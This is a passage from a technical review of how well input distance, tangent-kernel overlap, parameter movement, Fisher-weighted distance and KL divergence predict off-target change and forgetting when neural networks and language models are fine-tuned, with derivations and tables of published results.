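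*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the tangent kernel itself as a model-specific measure of similarity, instead of a separate distance between inputs. Its analysis requires only that the ranking of which inputs a training step affects most stays fairly stable. This is a weaker assumption than the constant kernel of the lazy regime, but a ranking does not give the size of the off-target change.

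Most language models rescale their internal activations at every layer, which limits how much the length of an input vector can affect the output. The covariance-scale result may therefore matter less for these models than for the ones Awasthi and colleagues tested.

### How far the refutation reaches

The covariance-scale experiment refutes the claim that nearer inputs always change more. It does not show that overlap predicts better than distance, because the two rise together. In the linear model, the squared tangent-space overlap is c/80 and the expected squared distance between whole inputs of five tokens is 5(c + 1), so each can be calculated from the other. Distance therefore predicts spillover as well as overlap does in this experiment, but spillover increases with distance, contrary to what people expect.

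The subspace experiment is stronger evidence against distance, although Awasthi and colleagues do not use it that way. A token from either population has an expected squared length of 1 from its six main directions, plus 80τ² from noise with variance τ² in each coordinate. Inputs from A and B are independent and have mean zero, so their expected inner product is zero, and

E‖x − x′‖² = E‖x‖² + E‖x′‖² = 10(1 + 80τ²)

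for whole inputs. The number of shared directions does not appear. Yet spillover in the linear model rose about 60-fold as that number went from zero to six. (A figure caption in the paper describes B as moving farther away in this experiment too, but on average it does not.)

The next table compares three measures that use only the inputs. It ignores the noise and takes 80 as the largest c.

| Quantity | Subspace experiment, from no shared directions to six | Covariance-scale experiment, from c = 1 to c = 80 |
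|---|---|---|
| Mean squared distance | 10 to 10 | 10 to 405 |
| Mean squared cosine of the angle | about 0 to 0.033 | 0.0025 to 0.0025 |
| Mean squared inner product | about 0 to 0.83 | 0.06 to 5 |
| Spillover, linear model | 0.0026 to 0.1555 | rises |

Spillover rises in both experiments, and only the inner product rises with it. The mean square of the inner product is Tr(Σ₁Σ₂), the quantity in the earlier bound for Gaussian inputs. These results favour inner products over distances, but they don't show that gradients predict better than inputs, because the two are identical in a linear model.

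Distance to the nearest fine-tuning example might also predict spillover better than average distance does. When the populations share directions, squared distances vary more from pair to pair, with their standard deviation growing from just under 2 to about 2.6 around a mean of 10. The nearest fine-tuning example therefore tends to be closer when more directions are shared, so its distance could track spillover to some extent. Awasthi and colleagues did not test this.

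Neither experiment varies distance while holding overlap fixed, but the result for a linear model is easy to work out. Suppose every off-target input moves by the same vector, perpendicular to all the fine-tuning inputs. The parameter update lies in the span of the fine-tuning inputs, so a given update changes the off-target outputs by the same amount however far the off-target inputs move.

### Similar inputs and similar rules

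Input distance also doesn't reflect what the model has to learn. Researchers study this with teacher-student models, in which a student model learns from labels generated by a teacher function. This lets them vary the similarity of two tasks' inputs separately from the similarity of the rules that map inputs to labels.

In *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues (2021) analysed a linear student that learns two tasks in turn, each from its own teacher. The student forgot least when the tasks shared few input coordinates and the teachers' weights were similar. In some cases it first forgot much of the old task and then recovered part of it as training on the new task continued, which they call overshoot. A short training run can therefore cause more off-target change than a long one.

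Two tasks can also be similar at one stage of a network and different at another. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) distinguishes between the features a network extracts and the readout that turns them into an answer. For example, counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but can share a readout.

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, derived exact formulas for a linear model in which hidden variables generate both the inputs and the labels. Let a be the correlation between the two tasks' input features and b the correlation between their readouts. The student fits the first task and then the second, and its error on the first task becomes

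a² × (1 − 2ab + a²)

in units where an untrained student's error is 1. Because the student had fitted the first task exactly, this error is also the mean squared change in its outputs on that task's inputs, which is twice the spillover.

The bracketed term is the student's mean squared residual, which is its error on the second task before training on it. Off-target change is therefore the product of an input-similarity factor and a residual factor, similar to the lower bound that Awasthi and colleagues prove. The similarity of the rules affects only the residual.

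| Input similarity a | Rule similarity b | Mean squared residual | Mean squared off-target change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the input features are identical, off-target change ranges from 0 to 2 depending only on the rule. The average distance between the two tasks' inputs is the same in every row, for the same reason as in the subspace experiment. When the rules are identical, the change is largest at an input similarity of 0.5, because there is less left to learn when the tasks are more similar, and they interfere less when they are less similar.

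Other work supports the role of shared features. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) found more forgetting when two tasks used the same features in misaligned ways than when they used separate features. In simulations of a model that learns from its own outputs, *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) found that performance on the old task fell more when features overlapped more, under both training objectives tested.

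*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) seems to show the opposite. In its image experiments, forgetting of the first task increased as a later task shared fewer classes with it. Hiratani's formula may explain this. Photographs of different classes are still similar as inputs, so replacing the classes may reduce the similarity of the rules (b) much more than the similarity of the inputs (a). If a stays near 1 while b falls, the formula predicts steadily more off-target change.

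Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, extended the theory to deep, very wide networks that use one readout for all tasks. In a simplified version of their theory, forgetting after two tasks is

2 × (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity)

Relevant-feature similarity measures the extent to which the features that determine the labels lie in the part of feature space that both tasks share. Rule similarity measures how similarly the two tasks use those shared features. To test the formula, Shan and colleagues built pairs of tasks from photographs. They labeled some photographs +1 or −1 and the rest, which served as distractors, 0. They varied how many photographs the tasks shared, how many of the shared ones were distractors, and how many labels flipped between tasks.

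The formula predicted forgetting accurately, but plain overlap between the tasks' input features did not affect how much was forgotten. Two tasks could share many photographs with little forgetting if the shared photographs were distractors or kept their labels. The formula also held for standard series of image tasks, in networks with one to nine hidden layers. Shan and colleagues conclude that a measure based only on input features is unlikely to predict forgetting. Tangent-space overlap without the residual has the same problem, because it also ignores the new labels.

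## Does parameter movement predict off-target change, and does output change do better?

Unlike input distance and tangent-space overlap, parameter movement depends on the new labels. But it measures only the size of an update, and two updates of the same size can have very different effects on off-target outputs.

### Why size alone is not enough

Suppose a linear model has two parameters and the population tangent kernel diag(1, 0.01), so off-target outputs respond much more to the first parameter than to the second. For a parameter change Δ, spillover is ½ · ΔᵀK_offΔ:

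- The update (1, 0) gives ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5.
- The update (0, 5) gives ½ × 0.01 × 5² = 0.125.

The second update moves the parameters five times as far and causes a quarter of the spillover.

Movement still limits spillover, which here is at most half the squared movement, so moving the parameters by 0.1 cannot cause more than 0.005 of spillover. Along any one direction, spillover also grows with the square of the movement, so movement could rank a run's checkpoints by spillover if the run keeps moving in the same direction. If two runs move in different directions, the same amount of movement can cause up to 100 times as much spillover in one as in the other.

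The units of parameter movement are also partly arbitrary. A model with output a × b × x computes the same function whether a and b are both 1, or a is 10 and b is 0.1. Doubling every output by changing b alone moves b by 1 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. ReLU networks can be rescaled in the same way, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

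*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) gives an example from the language model Qwen3-0.6B. The "real update" in the table is the difference between the model's released base and instruction-tuned versions. Altaf replaced it with random updates of the same size in every weight matrix, then tested the models on school mathematics problems and Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity means better prediction of the text.

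| Model | Problems solved | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | 18.1 |
| Base + real update | 64.5% | 50.1 |
| Base + random update of the same size | 4.1–4.8% | 33.1 |
| Base + random directions, same singular values as the real update | 5.8% | 33.1 |

The random update in the last row has the same Euclidean norm, spectral norm and rank as the real one, because all three depend only on singular values. The random update ruined the model's performance in mathematics, while the real update improved it by five points. (This gain is approximate because the base and instruction-tuned models received different prompts.) On Wikipedia text, however, the real update did more damage than the random one. A measure that gives both updates the same value therefore cannot predict either difference.

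Size may matter more when edits accumulate. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that the norm of the edited matrix always grew with the number of edits, across several editing methods, and linked this growth to the eventual breakdown of edited models.

### Weighting movement by its effect

For a model that outputs probabilities, the weights in Fisher-weighted distance come from the Fisher information matrix,

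F = E[J_xᵀ (diag(p_x) − p_x p_xᵀ) J_x]

where J_x is the Jacobian of the raw scores, p_x lists the model's probabilities at input x, and E is the average over off-target inputs. This is the population tangent kernel with an extra factor that converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. For a small parameter change, the average KL divergence between the old and new outputs is about ½ · ΔᵀFΔ. This has the same form as the spillover of a linear model, with F in place of K_off.

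Fisher-weighted distance therefore combines parameter movement with a tangent-space measure. It uses the same kind of matrix as tangent-space overlap, but applies it to the update that training made rather than to the weakest direction training could have taken. The same weighting, computed over the right inputs, can identify the parameter directions that most affect a particular behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

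The full matrix is too large to store for most networks, so practical versions usually keep only its diagonal. The diagonal can fail to distinguish an update that causes spillover from one that doesn't. For example, with the single off-target input (1, −1), the update (1, 1) leaves the output unchanged, while the update (1, −1) changes it by 2 and causes a spillover of 2. The diagonal gives both parameters a weight of 1, so it predicts a spillover of 1 for both updates.

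*MixSD* (2026), which proposes a way to teach language models new facts, separates an update's direction from its size. Its Fisher alignment ratio is the average curvature along the update divided by the average curvature over random directions. In the earlier example, the ratio is about 2 for (1, 0) and 0.02 for (0, 5). The table gives correlations with forgetting over about 40 checkpoints for each model size.

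| Measure | 1.7B parameters | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared movement | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Fisher alignment ratio | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Direction was clearly a better predictor of off-target change than the size of the parameter movement. Part of the gap may come from the choice of runs. Ordinary fine-tuning and the new method often moved the parameters by similar amounts, so size varied too little to explain much of the difference in off-target change.

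Experiments that change the update provide stronger evidence. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), recall of old facts collapsed while OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, learned new ones. Removing the strongest singular direction from each weight update left accuracy on the old facts close to its original level, although that direction held only about 15% of the update's squared size. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left accuracy on the old facts at its post-training level. Removing the strongest direction also lowered accuracy on the new facts, so that direction carried some of the new learning.

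*A Deafening Silence* (2026) addresses the same question by freezing parameters during training. In a Qwen model, freezing random rows of the output layer reduced forgetting by 12.1% and learning by 4.5%. Freezing the entries in that layer that had the smallest recent gradients reduced forgetting by 42.7% without reducing learning.

### What rank adds

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions it uses in a weight matrix, and a low rank might suggest a narrow, targeted change. Shenfeld and colleagues found that every training method they tried produced full-rank updates. They also found no real difference between the methods in sparsity, the share of parameters that stay exactly the same. An apparent difference came from bfloat16, a number format so coarse that small changes round to zero. Training in a finer format gave identical performance and removed the sparsity.

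Softer measures of rank can give conflicting results for the same update. When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, 97.3% of the update's singular values were at least 1% of the largest, close to the 99.6% for random noise. Stable rank, the squared size of the whole update divided by the squared size of its strongest direction, was 9.7% of its maximum, compared with 43.6% for noise. The update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. A reader who saw only the 97.3% would conclude that the change was diffuse.

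Even with a noise baseline, rank doesn't show what a model has learned. Altaf trained one model to prefer the better of two answers, and trained a control on the same pairs with half the labels swapped at random. On new pairs, the first model chose the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%. The two updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank, 5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum. Training on text with scrambled word order produced the most concentrated updates.

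### The same movement in different models

Parameter movement is also hard to compare between starting models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to their parameters. The noise raised perplexity on general web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. The noise experiment is the better test, because a fixed learning rate doesn't guarantee equal movement.

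The population tangent kernel suggests what changed. If every parameter receives independent noise with variance s², the expected spillover in a linearized model is

½ · s² · Tr(K_off)

The trace sums the off-target response over all parameter directions, so the result is what one would expect if longer pretraining raises the trace. Perplexity measures performance, but *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measures output change directly, using the KL divergence between a model's predictions with and without noise. This divergence rose during the pretraining of several large language models, partly because of the usual lowering of the learning rate late in pretraining.

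Greater sensitivity can outweigh the benefits of more pretraining, an effect that Springer, Goyal and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining. Before instruction tuning, OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on a set of science questions. They did not see this decline in OLMo-7B pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

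A model's sensitivity to fine-tuning depends on both the amount and the method of pretraining. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that more pretraining made small image models more stable during fine-tuning, but could make language models less stable. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that models were less sensitive to later updates when pretraining sought parameters where small changes have little effect on the loss. A limit on parameter movement that is safe for one checkpoint may therefore be too loose for another, even with the same architecture.

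### Penalizing movement

Awasthi and colleagues tested whether penalizing parameter movement prevents spillover, as it should if movement causes spillover regardless of direction. They fine-tuned their attention+MLP model on 100 examples and varied the number of directions that the two synthetic populations shared. The penalty substantially reduced movement, but spillover remained large when the populations shared many directions.

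It is unclear whether the penalty reduced spillover at all. Awasthi and colleagues write only that it did not eliminate spillover, and they plot the results without giving numbers. They also don't report how much of the edit the penalized models learned. A strong enough penalty must reduce spillover because it keeps the parameters, and therefore the outputs, almost unchanged, but it would also prevent the model from learning the edit.

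A linear example shows how a penalty could reduce parameter movement much more than spillover. The kernel is again diag(1, 0.01), both parameters start at zero, and the model is trained to output 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 0.1).

| | No penalty | Squared penalty of strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final parameters | (1, 10) | (0.91, 0.91) |
| Movement | 10.05 | 1.29 |
| Spillover | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Output at (1, 0) | 1 | 0.91 |
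| Output at (0, 0.1) | 1 | 0.09 |

The penalty reduces movement by 87% and spillover by 58%. It mostly prevents the second half of the edit, which needs the most movement, while most of the spillover from the first half remains.

A fairer test would compare penalized and unpenalized models that had learned the edit equally well. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* examines this trade-off between learning and damage and reports that, under fixed training conditions, task loss and broader ability follow a shared curve as training proceeds. Many stabilization methods mainly change how fast a model moves along that curve. Runs with similar Euclidean movement could still differ widely in how well they generalized, and leaving the curve required updates in directions of lower curvature. This supports Awasthi and colleagues' conclusion that controlling the size of an update is not enough.

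### Output change on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues used a small three-layer network to compare output change on the new task with the other measures. They trained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

In the digit task described earlier, any digit of the right parity (even or odd) is correct. One set of fine-tuning labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Other runs used reinforcement learning, which rewarded any answer with the right parity. Training at 15 learning rates and including checkpoints from the middle of training gave about 500 models per method.

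The best predictor was forward KL divergence, the average log ratio of old to new probabilities, weighted by the old ones. Suppose the starting model gives each of the five even digits a probability of 20%. If fine-tuning raises 0 to 96% and leaves 1% for each of the others, forward KL is 2.08. If it splits 97% equally between 0 and 4, forward KL is 1.44. The unchanged model has a forward KL of zero and answers the parity question just as well.

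The table gives R², the share of the variance in forgetting explained by a quadratic fit to each measure. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, new task | 0.80 |
| Euclidean change in output probabilities, new task | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 norm (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |
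| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Sparsity of weight change | not applicable |
| Rank of weight change | not applicable |
| Activation change, L1 norm | 0.52 |
| Activation change, Euclidean norm | 0.55 |

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the relationship by fine-tuning on correct labels chosen to minimize KL. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the outputs a model learns than on the training algorithm.

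The low score for Fisher-weighted distance is surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, so for small movements the distance should closely track output change on that task. One possible reason is that they used only the diagonal of the matrix, since the full matrix for a network of about 536,000 parameters would have almost 290 billion entries. Another is that the parameters moved too far for a matrix computed at one point to remain accurate. KL has neither problem because it is computed directly from the models' outputs. The result is therefore evidence against this way of computing the weights, but only weak evidence against weighting parameter movement by its effect on outputs.

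The design may also have favoured KL. The digit and clothing tasks share the network's ten outputs, so training the network to answer 0 for every even digit could also make it more likely to choose clothing class 0. Output changes on the new task would then carry over to the old one more directly than they would between unrelated tasks.

### The dispute over KL in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and measured forgetting on six standard benchmarks. KL explained less of the variation on these tasks, with an R² of 0.71. They attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates, noting that the errors average zero. But this is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so it doesn't show whether the scatter comes from noise or from a cause the fit leaves out.

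Reinforcement learning produced smaller KL and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry task. Only the two that trained on the model's own current answers, rather than answers from elsewhere, kept KL low, and they did so whether or not they also trained on wrong answers.

*Retaining by Doing* found the same advantage for reinforcement learning but a weaker link to KL, with a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of 0.27 for a straight-line fit). This correlation comes from 18 runs covering two small models, three target tasks and three training methods.

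Much of this weakness comes from pooling the tasks. KL ranged from 35 to 1,255 on the arithmetic task but never exceeded 62 on the other two, while forgetting covered a similar range on all three. Correlations calculated from the published values within each task are much higher, at 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both general knowledge and arithmetic. But each is based on only six runs and mostly reflects the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

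KL was much worse at ranking the supervised runs. One supervised method used correct answers generated by the starting model, and the other used answers from a larger model. In four of the six pairs with the same model and task, the run with the larger KL lost less accuracy on other tasks. For example, when Qwen 2.5 1.5B was trained on general knowledge, KL was 3.0 with its own answers and 9.2 with the larger model's, but the loss was 14.0 points with its own answers and 11.9 with the larger model's.

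*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also found mixed results in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. After training on one dataset, KL had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting in both models. On a biomedical dataset, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation came from only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

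Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning makes little difference. *Retaining by Doing* found a similar balance of learning and forgetting with and without one, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that removing the penalty caused no large drop in performance. These results are consistent with the link between KL and forgetting, because reinforcement learning already keeps KL small without a penalty.

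### Why change on the new task can stand in for change on the old one

The firmest mathematical links between KL and forgetting involve the old task's inputs. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) considers a model whose predictions on the old task already match the true label frequencies. For such a model, forgetting, measured as the rise in cross-entropy loss on the old task, equals the average forward KL between its old and new predictions there. The two can differ if the model's original predictions don't match those frequencies.

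*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound that does not need perfect predictions. If each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, its argument implies

drop in average score ≤ √(H · D ÷ 2)

where H is the length of the answers in tokens and D is the average KL per token on the old task. With D = 0.001 and 200-token answers, the score could fall by at most 0.32. With 2,000-token answers the limit is 1, which rules nothing out.

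Neither result covers KL on the new task. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) builds on the link that Shenfeld and colleagues found, but states the link as an assumption and applies it only to models that are equally successful on the new task. The link can fail because the same change on the training examples can have no effect on one off-target population and a large effect on another.

Tangent-space overlap helps to explain when output change on the fine-tuning examples should predict off-target change. The lower bound that Awasthi and colleagues prove grows with both the overlap and this output change. If the inputs and the starting model are fixed, only the output change varies. This was roughly true of the parity experiment, where the runs shared the same two tasks and differed in their labels and training methods. The synthetic experiments of Awasthi and colleagues varied the overlap instead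 of the output change, so neither study directly compares the two measures.

The product of the two would be a natural candidate for predicting spillover, but it would usually underestimate the spillover. The product is also unknown until training begins, unless the new labels fix the outputs exactly.

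## Does the linear approximation hold during real fine-tuning?

Every forecast that uses the starting model's gradients treats them as fixed during fine-tuning, which is nearly true in the lazy regime. If training leaves that regime, the forecast can be wrong even when the gradients are exact.

### The error and how to measure it

For a parameter change Δ, Taylor's theorem gives

f_after(x) = f_before(x) + J_xΔ + error, where size of error ≤ ½ · β‖Δ‖²

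Here β limits how fast the Jacobian at x changes as the parameters move. The spillover theorem assumes the same smoothness. The linear term grows in proportion to the parameter movement, while the error grows with the square of the movement, so halving the movement halves the error relative to the linear term.

If β is 1 and the parameters move by 0.1, the error of the linear approximation is at most 0.005. When the output at a fine-tuning input changes by 1 per unit of movement, the linear term is 0.1, so the error is at most 5% of it. When an off-target output changes by only 0.1 per unit, the linear term is 0.01, and the error could be as much as 50% of it. Curvature can therefore cause the largest relative errors in predictions of low spillover.

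There are two ways to test the approximation. The simpler one takes the parameter change Δ from a finished fine-tuning run, adds J_xΔ to the starting model's output, and compares the result with the fine-tuned model's output. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) call this post-hoc linearization in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. It takes only a few times the compute of an ordinary forward pass. The stricter test trains the linearized model separately and compares it with the fine-tuned model. A run can pass the first test and fail the second if curvature at the fine-tuning inputs leads the two models to different parameters.

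A test of a spillover forecast should use off-target inputs. Most researchers have instead tested linearity on the new task.

### Language models as kernel methods

Malladi and colleagues introduced the kernel view of language-model fine-tuning to explain why a model with over 100 million parameters can learn from a few dozen examples without overfitting. If fine-tuning is approximately linear, it amounts to regression with a fixed tangent kernel, which is much easier to analyse.

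They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. A prompt turned each task into a blank to fill. For example, a film review might be followed by "It was", and the model would choose between "great" and "terrible". A task showed kernel behaviour if it met three conditions:

- Regression with the starting model's kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
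- Post-hoc linearization recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2.

Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met these conditions, and five consistently failed to. The table shows accuracy after training on 64 examples per label for one of the successful tasks and all five failures.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Fixed kernel |
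|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Polarity of short phrases (MPQA) | 84.8% | 81.2% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| The same, for image captions (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Malladi and colleagues attribute these failures to the prompts. They prove that fine-tuning becomes linear as a network gets wider if the pretrained model also gets ever closer to solving the prompted task before fine-tuning. This is the small-residual condition again. The prompt for TREC was only a colon, which gave the model little information about the task, and the prompts for MNLI and SNLI often produced ungrammatical sentences.

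That explanation does not fit every case. On MNLI and SNLI, the pretrained model did much better than chance but the kernel did poorly. On RTE, another implication task, the pretrained model began near chance and the kernel did well. The prompt did matter in a separate comparison, though. When Malladi and colleagues replaced it with a newly trained output layer, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been 3 points.

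These thresholds are also too loose for predicting spillover. A linearized model could miss almost half of the improvement and still pass, and so could a kernel whose entries had all doubled.

### Penalizing distance from the start

Instead of hoping that fine-tuning stays linear, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* tries to make it so. The method adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, and switches the penalty off when moving further from the start would still reduce the loss on the new task. For squared error and a constant penalty, the paper bounds the gap between the network and its linearized version after training time t:

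gap ≤ 2L²R · (4MR/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

L limits how fast the outputs change with the parameters, M limits how fast the Jacobian changes, and R is the size of the residual. As λ approaches zero, the bound becomes 4L²MR²t², which grows with the square of training time. With a penalty, it eventually grows only linearly.

The bound keeps growing because the proof compares a penalized network with a linearized model that has no penalty. The bound is positive even if the network is exactly linear (M = 0). It therefore combines the effects of curvature and the penalty, and a weak penalty can raise it in short runs. Penalizing both models would give a cleaner test of linearity.

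The experiments used RoBERTa-base again, this time with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix and trains a low-rank matrix that is added to it. The two tasks were SST-2 and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The gap in the table is the Euclidean distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its linearized version.

| Penalty λ | CoLA: movement | Gap | Accuracy | SST-2: movement | Gap | Accuracy |
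|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 barely lowered accuracy, but it reduced the gap much less than the movement. On SST-2, movement fell by 87% and the gap by 17%. If the gap had been proportional to the square of the movement, it would have fallen by 98%. With weaker penalties, the gap was larger than with no penalty. In the theory, the two models train separately, so differences between their training paths may account for much of the gap.

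The two models' predictions still differed substantially. With a penalty of 10, the KL divergence between them on SST-2 was 0.43, which is about the divergence of a model that gives an answer a 99% probability from one that gives it 62%. The paper does not report how much fine-tuning changed the predictions in total, so it is unclear what share of the change the linearized model captured.

The check on the theory's smoothness assumption is also flawed, because the paper measures how fast the outputs change between different inputs, whereas the theorems require limits on how fast the outputs change with the parameters. The guarantee applies only to runs with the explicit penalty, as the paper stresses.

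### Weight disentanglement

Another way to get linearity is to fine-tune the linearized model itself. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did this to study task arithmetic, which edits a model by adding or subtracting task vectors. A task vector is the parameter change from fine-tuning on one task. Adding several to the starting model can give one model that handles all the tasks, and subtracting one can make the model forget that task.

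Earlier researchers had suggested that this works because fine-tuning is linear. To check, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image-classification tasks and then applied post-hoc linearization. Their published averages imply that fine-tuning raised the smallest model's accuracy from 48% to about 93%, while its linearized version reached only about 70%, keeping about 47% of the improvement. The linearized versions of the two larger models kept about 54% and 61%.

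They conclude that CLIP does not fine-tune in the linear regime. But on these rough averages, the two larger models would have passed the 50% test that Malladi and colleagues used. Part of the disagreement is over how close an approximation has to be.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain task arithmetic by a different property, weight disentanglement. For task vectors τ₁, τ₂ and so on, with scaling factors α₁, α₂ and so on, it requires

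f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_sτ_s) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t) if x belongs to task t, and f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to no task

Ideally, each update changes outputs only on its own task's inputs. They measure departures from this by counting how many predictions on each of two tasks change when the other task's update is added. Like accuracy, this count misses changes in confidence.

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a linearized model, the condition requires J_xτ to be zero at every input x of the other task. This is much weaker than requiring zero response along every direction in the fine-tuning tangent space, because it constrains only the direction that training took.

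Linearized models were more disentangled than ordinary ones. One likely reason is that their updates cannot interact. Suppose an off-target output is θ₁ × θ₂ and both parameters start at zero. The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) each leave the output at zero, but together they raise it to 1. The linearized model has no product term, so its output stays at zero even when both updates are applied.

Fine-tuning the linearized model kept this advantage and recovered most of the accuracy that post-hoc linearization had lost. In the first four rows of the table, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added the updates for all eight tasks. In the last two rows, they subtracted one update at a time while trying to preserve accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark.

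| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linearized fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after adding eight updates, smallest model | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| As a share of single-task accuracy | 76.5% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy after adding eight updates, largest model | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| As a share of single-task accuracy | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy on the subtracted task, smallest model (lower is better) | 24.0% | 10.9% |
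| ImageNet accuracy after subtraction, smallest model | 60.7% | 60.8% |

However, linearity alone is not enough to separate tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment from random parameters instead of pretrained ones. In the smallest model, linearized fine-tuning averaged 27.8% accuracy on single tasks, but adding the updates together gave 3.8%, no better than the untrained network. Pretraining must therefore help separate the tasks. In the pretrained model, they found kernel patterns that were concentrated on the images of one task, such as satellite photographs, and much weaker on the images of another, such as cars.

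Later work has tried to strengthen the separation. Liu, Yin and colleagues prove that a linearized model is disentangled if different tasks depend on entirely different internal features. Because real tasks share features, the researchers add a training penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update towards being perpendicular to each other, and report that it improves several task-arithmetic methods. They also note that the columns of CLIP's pretrained weight matrices are nearly perpendicular, and take this as a sign of specialised features. This is weak evidence, because random columns with 768 entries are typically within about 2 degrees of perpendicular.

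*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) combines linearized fine-tuning with a penalty based on estimated curvature. This further reduced the number of changed predictions, and most of the remaining errors occurred when the updates were scaled up beyond their original size. Many researchers still assume linearity without testing it. For example, *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026) assumes it for small task vectors.

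### Fine-tuning that learns new features

A linearized model can only recombine the features that the starting model already has. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change them, which researchers call rich or feature learning, in contrast to lazy learning. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work out when each happens in a simple network. It multiplies each input coordinate by

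v⁺w⁺ − v⁻w⁻

and training changes all four weights. The model is linear in its inputs but not in its parameters.

A two-coordinate example shows how feature learning can make a forecast wrong. All the weights start at the same value, so every output starts at zero, and gradient descent in tiny steps trains the network to output 1 at (2, 1). The off-target changes depend on the starting value, but the tangent-kernel forecast of them does not.

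| Off-target input | Forecast | Actual, weights start at 1 | Actual, weights start at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

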